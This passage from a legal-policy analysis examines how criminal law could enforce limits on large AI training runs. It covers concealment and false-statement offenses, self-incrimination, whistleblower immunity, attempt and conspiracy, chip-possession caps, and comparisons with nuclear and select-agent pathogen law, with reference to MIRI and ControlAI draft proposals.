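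A law that barred all support for a listed developer would be harsher on the developer's own staff. The material-support statute treats working under a terrorist group's direction as support, so under a similar law, a cook at Larkfield who knew about the listing could be guilty just for doing their job. Employees would need time to resign, and the law should exempt people whose jobs have nothing to do with training.

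A drafting slip may defeat the immunity that ControlAI's draft gives good-faith whistleblowers. Section 24 protects them only from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement. The offense of developing or facilitating superintelligence, which carries a life sentence, is in Part 2. On a literal reading, a Coldharbour technician who reported Fenwick would be immune from a charge of obstructing an inspector but could still be charged with the superintelligence offense.

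## Should hiding a training run be a crime of its own?

In the opening example, Larkfield answered an inspector's letter by claiming that its chips were running weather simulations. That lie would be easier to prove than the illegal run. If investigators find a language model's weights on Larkfield's machines, a jury can conclude that the chips were not only running weather simulations, even without knowing exactly how much compute the training used.

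The regulator would lose this advantage if it asked companies to declare their total compute. Suppose Larkfield had instead declared a run of 9 × 10^24 operations. Prosecutors could prove the figure false only by working out the true one, which would mean settling the arguments about utilization and number formats. A declaration should ask for facts outsiders can check, such as how many chips the company used, where, on which dates and for whom, and the regulator can calculate the total from those.

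A false declaration can also do harm before anyone trains anything. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments locate existing chips partly through mandatory reporting, backed by supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors can't search every warehouse, so they would often have to compare what they find with what owners declared. An owner who leaves 5,000 chips off the list weakens that check even if nobody has used the chips yet.

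Critics of concealment offenses worry that prosecutors will use them to avoid proving the underlying crime. In 2004 a jury convicted the businesswoman Martha Stewart of lying to investigators about a sale of shares, although prosecutors never charged her with insider trading. A law against hiding training runs would encourage similar prosecutions, so the offense should require a deliberate lie about a material fact.

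### What American law already covers

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even when not under oath. Prosecutors use the section routinely. They brought 218 cases and won 190 convictions in the first half of fiscal year 2026, according to TRAC, which tracks federal prosecutions.

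Even a bare "no" to federal agents can be a crime if it is false. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a union official who had falsely denied taking money from an employer. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result but warned that agents could manufacture a crime by asking a question when they already knew the answer. An AI regulator could reduce that danger by asking its questions in writing and giving companies a few days to correct their answers.

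Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", which seems to describe disguising training as other work. But courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out an official's concealment convictions because no law required him to volunteer the important details he had left out when asking for ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist. Without a duty to declare training, a developer could often disguise it lawfully. Developers also have innocent reasons to mask what their chips are doing, such as keeping it secret from rivals and hackers. A disguise offense should therefore require intent to mislead the regulator.

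Dahl's deletion of the logs fits another section, 18 U.S.C. 1519, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal. The section sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal matter, including one the person only expects. It probably covers weights too. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized grouper overboard after an officer told him to keep them as evidence. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, and the main opinion limited "tangible object" to things people use to record or preserve information. A drive full of weights easily meets that test, but a pile of scrapped processors might not.

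Both sections apply only where a federal agency has authority over the matter. They would be much more useful if Congress gave an agency authority over training and required developers to report to it.

### The 2023 reporting rule

The United States had the beginnings of such a duty for about a year. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information on large AI models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping industry ready to support national defense. The department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months. They would also have had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000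 H100s counted in 16-bit operations. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds.

The penalty was small. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, a person who willfully fails to provide required information faces up to one year in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. A general sentencing statute raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of failure to comply* also lets the department subpoena a company that ignores a survey and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million on H100s, so the fine would hardly matter to anyone who could afford the run.

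The proposal made silence riskier for a company that had given notice once, because the company would have had to confirm for each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. To hide a run, it would have had to sign a false statement, which would have raised the maximum sentence from one year to five. A future law could copy this simply by requiring every large owner of chips to file a return, even with nothing to report.

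President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final. Training at that scale was legal, so reporting a run did not mean admitting to a crime, whereas under a ban it would.

### Two years or life

Section 19 of ControlAI's May draft for the UK makes concealment an offense, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. To commit it, a person must intend to conceal information relevant to the law's enforcement, and must either give false information under section 12 or 13 or destroy, alter or hide information that those sections require.

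The offense is narrower than it looks. Neither section 12, which covers companies that supply or control computing power, nor section 13, which covers precautions in development, expressly requires a developer to declare a training run. Section 19 might not cover Larkfield's lie, because inspectors get their power to demand explanations from section 25. Obstructing an inspector under section 25 also carries up to two years in prison, but the power appears to apply only during a visit, and Larkfield was answering a letter. Dahl's deletion of the logs would be an offense if regulations required her to keep them, or if the government had already sent her a preservation notice. ControlAI could fix most of this by extending section 19 to any false answer to the regulator and any deliberate destruction of relevant records.

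| Conduct | US federal law now | UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| Not declaring a run | No general duty | No express duty on developers |
| Lying to the regulator | Up to 5 years | Up to 2 years, with gaps |
| Destroying logs or weights | Up to 20 years | Up to 2 years if a rule or notice required keeping them |
| Disguising training as other work | Up to 5 years if there was a duty to disclose it | Not clearly covered |
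| Obstructing an inspector | Up to 5 years if it obstructs a pending agency proceeding (18 U.S.C. 1505) | Up to 2 years |

The bigger problem is the gap between two years for concealment and life for developing superintelligence. Suppose Dahl expects ten years if a jury convicts her of the main offense, and thinks conviction is 80 percent likely with the logs and 20 percent without them. Her expected sentence is eight years if she keeps the logs, and two years plus at most two more for concealment if she deletes them. The longer the sentence for the main offense, the more she gains by deleting the logs.

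English law partly closes this gap already. Perverting the course of justice is a separate offense with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and it could apply if Dahl deleted the logs to defeat a prosecution she expected. But sentences are usually far below the maximum. Parliament faced a similar problem with suspects who refuse to hand over encryption keys, and set a maximum of two years for most cases and five for cases involving national security or child indecency. A training law could likewise keep a two-year maximum for hiding a lawful project and set a much higher one for hiding an illegal project.

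In the US, destroying records carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, the same as the main offense in the Sanders bill, so Dahl would gain less by deleting the logs. The drawback is that someone who shreds the records of a trivial breach faces the same maximum.

### When a declaration is a confession

Suppose Congress bans training above 10^24 FLOP and also requires people to declare any run above that limit. Only people who have broken the law, or are about to, would have anything to declare. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, and in 1968 the Supreme Court applied it to two laws of this kind.

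The first was a gambling tax. Bookmakers had to register every year and pay $50, although almost every state banned their business. Tax offices gave prosecutors lists of those who had paid. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), a Connecticut gambler who had not registered won his case because the privilege against self-incrimination was "a complete defense". The Court rejected its earlier reasoning that a gambler could avoid the problem by not gambling, because the privilege protects "the guilty and imprudent as well as the innocent and foresighted". It also held that the privilege can cover acts a person has only planned, so requiring the declaration before the training run would not necessarily avoid the problem.

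The other law required people to register machine guns, short-barreled shotguns and similar weapons. It exempted most people who had obtained them properly, so the duty to register fell mainly on people who had not. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court again held that the privilege was a full defense, even though the charge was possessing an unregistered gun rather than failing to register it. ATF, the federal agency that enforces the firearms law, says in its history *National Firearms Act* that the decision left the law "virtually unenforceable".

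Congress rewrote the law within months. Now the maker, importer or seller registers the gun, and a buyer must wait for official approval before taking it. Someone who already has an unregistered gun no longer has to report himself. Prosecutors also can't use a registration against the person who filed it as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offense. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new law in *United States v. Freed* (1971), the hand-grenade case. The defendants argued that registration might incriminate them in future crimes, but the Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination doesn't extend that far.

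A training law could follow the same plan. Developers would apply for a license before a run, when they had no crime to disclose, and training without a license would be the crime. The law would not need a separate offense for failing to declare an illegal run. The drawback is that Larkfield would have no duty to tell anyone once it had passed the limit in May.

Another solution is to require declarations from a much wider group. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), a bootlegger had to file an income tax return like everyone else, because most of the questions were harmless. MIRI's two thresholds would suit this approach. If everyone had to declare runs above 10^22, most declarations would concern lawful research, and a person who had exceeded 10^24 would still have to file but could refuse to answer particular questions. The government could also require developers to keep their logs.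 In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to hand over sales records that price regulations required him to keep and that he would have kept anyway. Training logs are similar, at least where training is normally a licensed business rather than a crime.

### Companies and immunity

The confession problem is much smaller for AI developers than it was for bookmakers, because companies do nearly all large training. American courts have held since 1906 that a company has no privilege against self-incrimination, partly because the government could not regulate companies that could withhold their own records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), even the sole owner of two companies had to produce their papers, although prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had produced them himself. Larkfield would have to declare its illegal run. Dahl could refuse to sign the form, but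 Larkfield would then have to find someone else to sign it. The *Marchetti* defense would mainly help people who train models in their own names, and few of them can spend $14 million on a run of 10^25 operations.

Congress could offer immunity to these people and to employees with something to confess. The Court declined to create such immunity itself in *Marchetti* because Congress had clearly wanted prosecutors to see the registrations. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), it held that immunity is broad enough if prosecutors can use neither the person's statement nor any evidence it led them to. Prosecutors must prove that they have used neither, which can be hard. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal, testified to Congress under immunity, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. If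 Dahl declared the run under immunity, prosecutors would have to show that they had found Coldharbour's bills independently.

The Defense Production Act had its own immunity clause until 1970, when Congress replaced many such clauses with a general procedure. Each witness now needs a separate immunity order from a court or, in an agency's own proceedings, from the agency with the Attorney General's approval. That would be too slow for routine declarations, so a training law would need its own immunity clause. The clause should cover only training done before the declaration. If Dahl declared the run and then continued it, the later training would be a new crime.

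Companies have no constitutional claim to immunity, but offering it to those that confess might still be wise. The Justice Department lets a company avoid prosecution for price-fixing if it is the first in its cartel to confess, which gives every member a reason to confess quickly. A similar offer might break up a secret agreement between companies to split a training run. The offer should require the company to stop training and secure the weights, and it should end once an investigation begins. Otherwise, a developer could train in secret and confess only when an inspector arrived.

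A treaty would add a complication, because a declaration made in the US might reach foreign prosecutors. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that fear of prosecution abroad does not normally trigger the privilege against self-incrimination. But it left open an exception for cases where the US and other countries have passed similar criminal laws against an international offense and the US grants immunity in order to collect evidence for the others. A treaty that required every member to punish illegal training might create that situation.

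ControlAI's draft also makes it a crime to refuse an inspector an explanation without a reasonable excuse, and section 37 allows the government to use the answers in a prosecution. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had denied a company chief a fair trial by using answers he had been forced to give to government inspectors. Parliament later restricted the use of such answers under many other laws, and ControlAI should copy that restriction. The draft's self-reporting scheme would not provide the same protection, because it is meant for accidents and requires people to show that they had taken official precautions.

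### Employees who report a hidden run

The best witness to a hidden run is often someone who worked on it, and that person may be guilty too. ControlAI's draft would give good-faith whistleblowers immunity, provide secure, anonymous channels for reports, and make retaliation a crime. But the immunity also requires the person to have taken "reasonable steps to prevent breaches". A Larkfield engineer who complained to Dahl first might prompt her to delete the logs, while one who went to the police without telling her might not meet the condition. The draft should specify that a prompt report counts as a reasonable step.

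In the US, making unlicensed training a federal crime would automatically give employees some protection. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), it is a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to fire or otherwise deliberately retaliate against someone for truthfully telling a law enforcement officer about a federal offense. Another law protects people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime. Neither law gives an engineer immunity for her own part in the run, and the retaliation law does not protect someone who has told only her boss.

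Congress has previously failed to protect employees who report suspected violations only within their company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a company had fired an executive who reported suspected securities violations to senior management. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, because it protected only people who had reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Engineers who suspect that a training run is over the limit will often ask a colleague or manager first, partly because they have seen only part of the total and may be wrong. A training law should protect them from retaliation as soon as they ask.

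## Can stockpiling chips or planning a run be punished before training starts?

Suppose a Larkfield engineer goes to the police in January, when the company has bought 2,000 chips but has not trained anything. She brings an email in which Ines Dahl and the chief executive agree to pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute by May without applying for a license. If the police must wait for a finished model, they may be too late, because someone could copy the weights and a conviction would not recover the copies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new systems, which would be much more invasive.

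The training itself may also finish before police can get a search warrant. On somewhat optimistic assumptions, MIRI's researchers calculate that 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a little over a day, and 100,000 could do it in under three hours.

### Attempt

US federal law has no general crime of attempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025), so Congress has to add attempt to each offense it wants to cover. The Sanders bill does this. Prosecutors must usually prove both intent and a substantial step toward the crime. *Chapter 5.00 Attempts*, from the model jury instructions of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, states that "merely preparing" is not enough.

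Older tests focused on how much the accused still had to do, and courts acquitted people who were not dangerously close to finishing. The Model Penal Code focuses on what they have already done, which lets the police step in sooner, according to vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*. How soon the accused intends to act still matters, though. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit looked back at four cases in which courts had found a substantial step. All the defendants had finished planning, had the means to commit the crime and meant to do so soon, in three cases within about a day.

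The table shows how these tests apply to Larkfield, assuming that the email and other evidence prove the plan. Conspiracy, in the last column, requires only an agreement and a single act to advance it.

| What Larkfield has done so far | Older proximity tests | Substantial step | Conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 2,000 chips | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| Leased power for them and hired staff | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
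| Written the training code | Not guilty | Arguable | Guilty |
| Rented 10,000 more chips and set the run to start tomorrow | Arguable | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Started the run | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

English law is closer to the older tests. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had entered a school with a knife, rope and tape, apparently to kidnap a pupil. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not approached any pupils. A British prosecutor might therefore have to wait until Dahl started the run.

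A legislature can change when preparation becomes a punishable attempt by changing the main offense. If the crime is starting the run rather than passing the limit, setting up the run the day before is probably an attempt.

Attempt liability also depends on the mental state the main offense requires. Under the Model Penal Code, strict liability for a circumstance carries over to attempt. If the missing license were a strict-liability element, an engineer who set up the run because her manager had falsely told her that Larkfield had a license could be guilty of attempt before any training took place.

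### Conspiracy

The general federal conspiracy law, 18 U.S.C. 371, would let prosecutors charge Dahl and the chief executive in January. The act that advances their agreement need not itself be a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law*, so buying the chips is enough. The maximum is five years in prison, a quarter of the maximum in the Sanders bill. Larkfield could be guilty too, because a company can conspire through its employees. New staff who know nothing about the plan would not be guilty.

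A conspiracy charge would not cover every case. Dahl could not conspire alone, or with an undercover officer who only pretended to agree. Without the email, prosecutors might have no evidence of an agreement to train without a license, because a developer that plans to apply for one in March buys the same chips, hires the same people and writes the same code.

Preparation therefore stops being lawful when a developer decides to train without a license and acts on that decision. A legislature could make this point easier to identify by requiring developers to apply before they rent or connect enough chips for a large run. Honest developers would then have dated proof of their intentions, and if a developer assembled 10,000 chips without applying, that would be some evidence that it planned to train without a license.

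### Plans that fail or stop

Suppose Dahl wrongly calculates that 200 H100s will reach 10^25 by May, but they would actually need about four years. She could still be guilty of attempt, because courts generally judge the accused on the facts as she believed them to be. For the same reason, the police could catch her by selling nonworking chips to her. MIRI's researchers list such stings among the ways to find hidden clusters.

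A mistake about the law, by contrast, does not turn a legal plan into an attempted crime. If Dahl wrongly thinks the limit is 10^24 and secretly plans a run of 5 × 10^24, she has not attempted a crime, because the run she plans is legal.

The law should also make an exception for hopeless plans. A hobbyist with eight H100s who announces that he will pass 10^25 FLOP would need about a century to do it. Congress could copy the Model Penal Code, which lets a judge reduce or dismiss a charge when the conduct is so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the accused is dangerous.

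A person who abandons a planned crime can still be punished. Under the Model Penal Code, abandoning an attempt is a defense unless the person was only postponing the crime or quit because success had become less likely. Federal law has no such defense once the person has taken a substantial step. A conspirator who withdraws avoids liability for what the others do later, but is still guilty of the conspiracy.

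This is a poor rule for AI training, where the main aim is to stop the run. If Dahl has second thoughts on March 31, she should gain something by canceling the run. A training statute could give a full defense to anyone who stops before reaching the limit and tells the regulator, provided they do both before learning of an investigation.

### Possession

A possession offense makes holding the object the crime, so a court does not have to decide how close the accused came to committing a further crime. Such offenses are easiest to justify for objects with few innocent uses, such as plates for printing counterfeit money. AI chips have many innocent uses, so a drafter has to add another element to the offense, and existing law has two models for doing so.

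Drug law makes some possession offenses depend on intent. Pseudoephedrine is an ordinary cold medicine and also an ingredient of methamphetamine. Under 21 U.S.C. 841(c), a person who possesses it intending to make an illegal drug faces up to 20 years in prison. The equivalent for chips would be: *it is an offense to possess or rent AI chips, intending to use them for an unlicensed run.* Larkfield would be guilty in January because the email shows its intent, though prosecutors would probably have no case without that email.

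The law on biological weapons adds a quantity test. Under 18 U.S.C. 175(a), anyone who possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. Congress added section 175(b) in 2001 for cases where prosecutors cannot prove that purpose. It covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose, such as genuine research, does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. The maximum prison sentence is ten years, according to the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013). Germs still in their natural environment are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004) notes that chemical weapons law similarly covers a toxic chemical's ingredients unless the holder has a permitted purpose.

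A version for chips might read: *it is an offense knowingly to possess or rent more than 500 H100-equivalents if their number, or the way they are connected, is not reasonably justified by licensed training, running existing models, scientific computing, resale or another lawful purpose.*

The words about connections serve the same purpose as "type" in the original. A finished model can usually run on small groups of chips, without the fast network that ordinary large-scale training needs. This is partly why MIRI would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips. But weather simulations need fast networks too, so Larkfield could use its cover story to explain its network as well as its chips, until someone asked to see a forecast and it had none to show.

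A test based on quantity works less well for chips than for germs. Few people have an innocent reason to keep a large stock of anthrax, but companies often buy chips months before they need them, and a start-up with 2,000 idle chips may have failed to find customers. Jurors would have to decide how much spare capacity is reasonable in an industry they know little about.

Even the original biological weapons act has caused trouble, although Congress declared when it passed the act that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. In 2004, federal agents investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who kept harmless bacteria for his exhibitions, and issued subpoenas that cited the biological weapons law. Prosecutors eventually charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

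The intent version is therefore the better offense. The quantity test would work better as grounds for the regulator to demand an explanation, with a criminal penalty for lying in reply. Congress should also leave attempts out of any possession offense. Federal law punishes attempted possession of drugs with intent to distribute them, and a similar rule for chips would make Dahl a criminal for placing an order that the seller never filled.

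### The limit of 16 chips

MIRI's draft treaty mostly regulates chips regardless of their purpose. Governments would have to put any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A country could enforce this by making it a crime to knowingly keep such a cluster anywhere else. Prosecutors would only have to count the chips and prove what the owner knew.

The draft estimates that 16 H100s, its limit, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Individuals rarely own that many, and MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The researchers chose it because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even with fast 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. They also expected lower limits to be harder to enforce, though they say the limit may have to fall to eight, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as clearly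 safe.

The limit is easier to exceed than you might expect from the price. Two standard servers with eight H100 chips each are exactly at the limit, but a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is over it. Under the draft, chips in the same place also count as one cluster even if they aren't connected. Three research groups that share a building and own one H100 server each would therefore exceed the limit together, perhaps without knowing about each other's machines.

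Gaming computers might count too, since the draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware that people could repurpose for AI. MIRI says that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s equal between 48 and 160 PCs. A large internet café might have that many, though a household would not. A criminal statute should exempt ordinary consumer machines unless someone connects them for training, and should count only chips under the same person's control.

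A country with a higher training limit does not need as strict a chip limit. By MIRI's reasoning, a training limit of 10^25 would allow ten times as many unmonitored chips, or 160 H100s, which would exempt most university groups.

### What existing owners would need

A new chip limit would turn lawful owners into offenders unless they acted, and some would not hear about it. Those owners could cite *Lambert v. California*, because merely keeping a server is almost entirely passive. The offense should therefore require proof that the owner knew about the duty to act, and the regulator could use sellers' records to decide whom to notify.

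Owners also need time to comply before criminal penalties apply. The draft gives governments 120 days to find, register and consolidate every covered cluster, but its appendix allows up to two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. If the criminal penalty took effect on day 121, it would cover people the government might not find for another 20 months. The appendix starts with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and criminal penalties could follow the same order, reaching owners of the smallest clusters last.

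Most owners could keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a shared facility, but could keep using them remotely. Moving would be a modest burden for a software company but a bigger one for a hospital that keeps patient scans on its own network, so the regulator should be able to inspect some small clusters where they are.

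MIRI's researchers also suggest that governments could buy chips, subsidize electricity for owners who move them, and pay a reduced price for broken ones. In the US, some payment might be required. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, in that case raisins. An owner who keeps title to her chips and can still use them would have a weaker claim to payment.

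New Zealand's 2019 gun buyback shows how a government can set prices. After the Christchurch mosque shootings, Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons, and the government paid owners a percentage of a published base price, with the percentage depending on the gun's condition. Chips lose value quickly, and a ban would lower their price further, so a fair chip buyback would pay what they were worth just before the ban was announced. It should exclude chips bought after the announcement, or speculators would buy chips to sell to the government.

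Some owners may also have broken the law already. When Congress rewrote the machine-gun law in 1968, it gave people 30 days to register illegal weapons without being prosecuted for possessing them. A chip amnesty should cover both late registration and unlawful possession, and it should last longer than 30 days because moving a cluster takes more work than filling in a registration form.

### Does this punish people for their thoughts?

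The main objection to all these offenses is that they punish people for what they intend to do. Buying chips is lawful, and only Dahl's plan makes it criminal. She might have changed her mind, or her lawyers might have made her apply for a license. Requiring a substantial step is supposed to prevent convictions for mere thoughts, but the law professor Norman Abrams, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, considers the Model Penal Code's version "a fairly weak limitation".

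Supporters can answer that legislatures already punish preparation for terrorism. In the UK, any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism carries up to life in prison if the person intends to commit the act or help someone else do so. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), an American appeals court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had promised an undercover agent that he would treat wounded al-Qaeda fighters and had given the agent phone numbers to pass on, although he never treated any fighters. The court held that a step toward supporting a terrorist group need not be a step toward an attack.

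Courts also tend to treat preparation as an attempt sooner when the threatened harm is greater, an idea that goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will want the law to intervene very early.

But terrorists intend to hurt people or to help those who do, while Dahl intends only to train a model without permission. Most models of that size have not caused a catastrophe. Unlicensed training is also itself a preparatory crime, banned because of what the model might later do, so punishing Dahl for buying chips would punish her for preparing to commit a preparatory crime. The comparison with terrorism is much stronger if a regulator has refused her a license because of a specific danger and she secretly goes ahead.

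The five-year maximum for conspiracy seems high enough for ordinary cases, and possession with intent should carry no more than that. Prosecutors should also have to prove an act, such as renting chips under a false name, that fits the illegal plan better than a lawful one.

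## What do the criminal laws on nuclear material and dangerous pathogens show?

American law already punishes unlicensed work with nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, whether or not anyone gets hurt. In both cases, an agency decides who may do the work, lists the materials it controls and sends inspectors. Prosecutors charge people who bypass the agency. These systems have run for decades, so a legislature can see which parts worked and which went wrong.

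### Reactors and bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats an unlicensed reactor and a homemade bomb as separate crimes. Section 2131 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone in the country from building, owning or using a nuclear facility, such as a reactor, without a license. Section 2077 requires permission to own or trade in plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials needed for a bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants the licenses, requires companies to account for their material and stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Under section 2272, a person who willfully breaks either rule faces up to ten years in prison, or life if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

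Section 2122 covers anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon, or who makes, buys or possesses one. Private companies can't get a license to do so. The minimum sentence is 25 years. Until 2004 the usual maximum was ten years, the same as for an unlicensed reactor. The section also covers Americans working abroad, whereas ControlAI's UK draft would not cover a British engineer who moved a whole project overseas.

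A third offense, 18 U.S.C. 831, covers stealing, smuggling or dangerously mishandling nuclear material, and usually carries up to 20 years in prison. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code defines the material by its physical properties, which a laboratory can test. For example, uranium is enriched if its ratio of isotopes 233 and 235 to isotope 238 is higher than in nature. In January 2025 Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors described as a leader in Japan's yakuza crime syndicates, pleaded guilty to trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar. He had offered it to an undercover agent, and an American laboratory found weapons-grade plutonium in the samples.

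In Britain, the Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998 makes it a crime to knowingly cause a nuclear explosion, punishable by up to life in prison. Parliament passed it to implement the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force. A nuclear explosion is easy to define and hard to hide, but once it happens, it is too late to prevent the harm. In 2001 Parliament therefore made it a crime to develop or possess a nuclear weapon, also with a maximum sentence of life. An offense for unauthorized AI training would likewise have to apply before the harm occurs.

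### Is 20 years a nuclear sentence?

Sanders and Casar describe their bill's 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The table compares it with the penalties for the federal nuclear offenses.

| Offense | Mental state | Usual prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a nuclear rule that has no penalty of its own (42 U.S.C. 2273) | Willfulness | Up to 2 years |
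| Running a nuclear facility or owning bomb material without a license (2272) | Willfulness | Up to 10 years |
| Stealing, smuggling or endangering people with nuclear material (18 U.S.C. 831) | Intention or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program (18 U.S.C. 832) | Willfulness or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
| Taking part in developing an atomic weapon (42 U.S.C. 2122) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
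| Sanders bill: breaking the ban or the pause | Intention or recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The claim is only loosely true. Developing an atomic weapon carries a minimum sentence of 25 years, which is longer than the bill's maximum. The closest match is section 832, which the U.S. Code titles *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*, but that offense involves helping terrorists.

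The closest comparison to an unlicensed training run is running a reactor without a license, which carries half the bill's 20-year maximum. Nuclear law also requires proof that the accused acted willfully, while the bill would punish recklessness. If the sponsors are right that superintelligence could overthrow the government, then building it on purpose is comparable to building a bomb, and 20 years is lenient. That comparison doesn't fit training an ordinary commercial model past 10^25 FLOP during the pause. Congress set different sentences for running an unlicensed reactor and building a bomb, and it could likewise set a lower maximum for breaking the pause than for building superintelligence on purpose.

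ControlAI's maximum of life imprisonment for developing superintelligence matches British nuclear law only for people who develop it intentionally. The British offense of developing a nuclear weapon isn't aimed at people who were careless about whether they were building one.

### How Congress built the pathogen list

The American rules on pathogens originated in a 1995 case that Morse (2015) describes in *Pathogen Security*. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection, using a faked letterhead to make his home look like a laboratory. The supplier sent the vials, but became suspicious when he called to complain about the delay, and alerted the authorities. Police found the vials unopened in his glove compartment. No law prohibited him from having plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty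 to wire fraud.

Congress responded in 1996 by telling health officials to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate shipments of them. From 1997, a laboratory had to register if it sent or received a listed agent, but not if it already had anthrax and never shipped any. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with anthrax, and the list it received was probably incomplete.

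A chip law that required registration only for new sales would have the same gap, since it would miss every chip already in a data center. Congress fixed the pathogen law in 2002 by requiring registration for possession. Laboratories must also accept inspections, and the government checks the background of anyone who will handle the agents. By the end of 2012, there were just over 400 registered facilities and about 13,000 approved people.

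The crimes in 18 U.S.C. 175b enforce this system. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison, as does transferring one to a person whom the sender "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered. Certain people, including fugitives and those with serious criminal convictions, may not possess the agents at all and face up to ten years in prison if they do.

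A "reasonable cause to believe" standard would matter to a cloud provider. In the earlier example, Coldharbour's sales manager noticed that a weather company employed no meteorologists, but she asked no questions. She would probably not be willfully blind, but she might have had reasonable cause to believe that the customer was a front for a barred developer. This standard suits pathogens because a sender has few customers and can check each registration. For computing, it would be fair only for large orders, and only if providers could also look up a license.

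The law refers to a list in regulations, so officials can update the list without asking Congress. They must review it at least every two years, and they added the virus that causes SARS in 2013. But in 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against William Christopher Gibbs, whom police had accused of possessing the poison ricin. Ricin was on the list, but the judge dismissed the charge because the statute cited the wrong sections of the regulations. Congress fixed this the following year by citing the whole part that contains the list. A training crime that takes its limit from a regulation or a treaty annex should likewise cite the whole part or annex that contains the limit.

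Registration also does little to stop misuse by people who already have lawful access. Investigators concluded that the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters came from a federal laboratory. The government later set stricter rules for 13 of the most dangerous agents, including checks on workers' suitability before and after they get access. A licensed AI company would have the same problem, because an employee could copy the weights or use the company's chips for an unauthorized run.

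### The 85 percent rule

Smallpox has its own offense, 18 U.S.C. 175c, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The offense covers any virus that "can cause human smallpox", a test based on what the virus can do. It also covers any derivative of the main smallpox virus that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of either that virus or the milder strain. Congress never explained the 85 percent test, but it may have feared that terrorists would alter the virus to resist vaccines.

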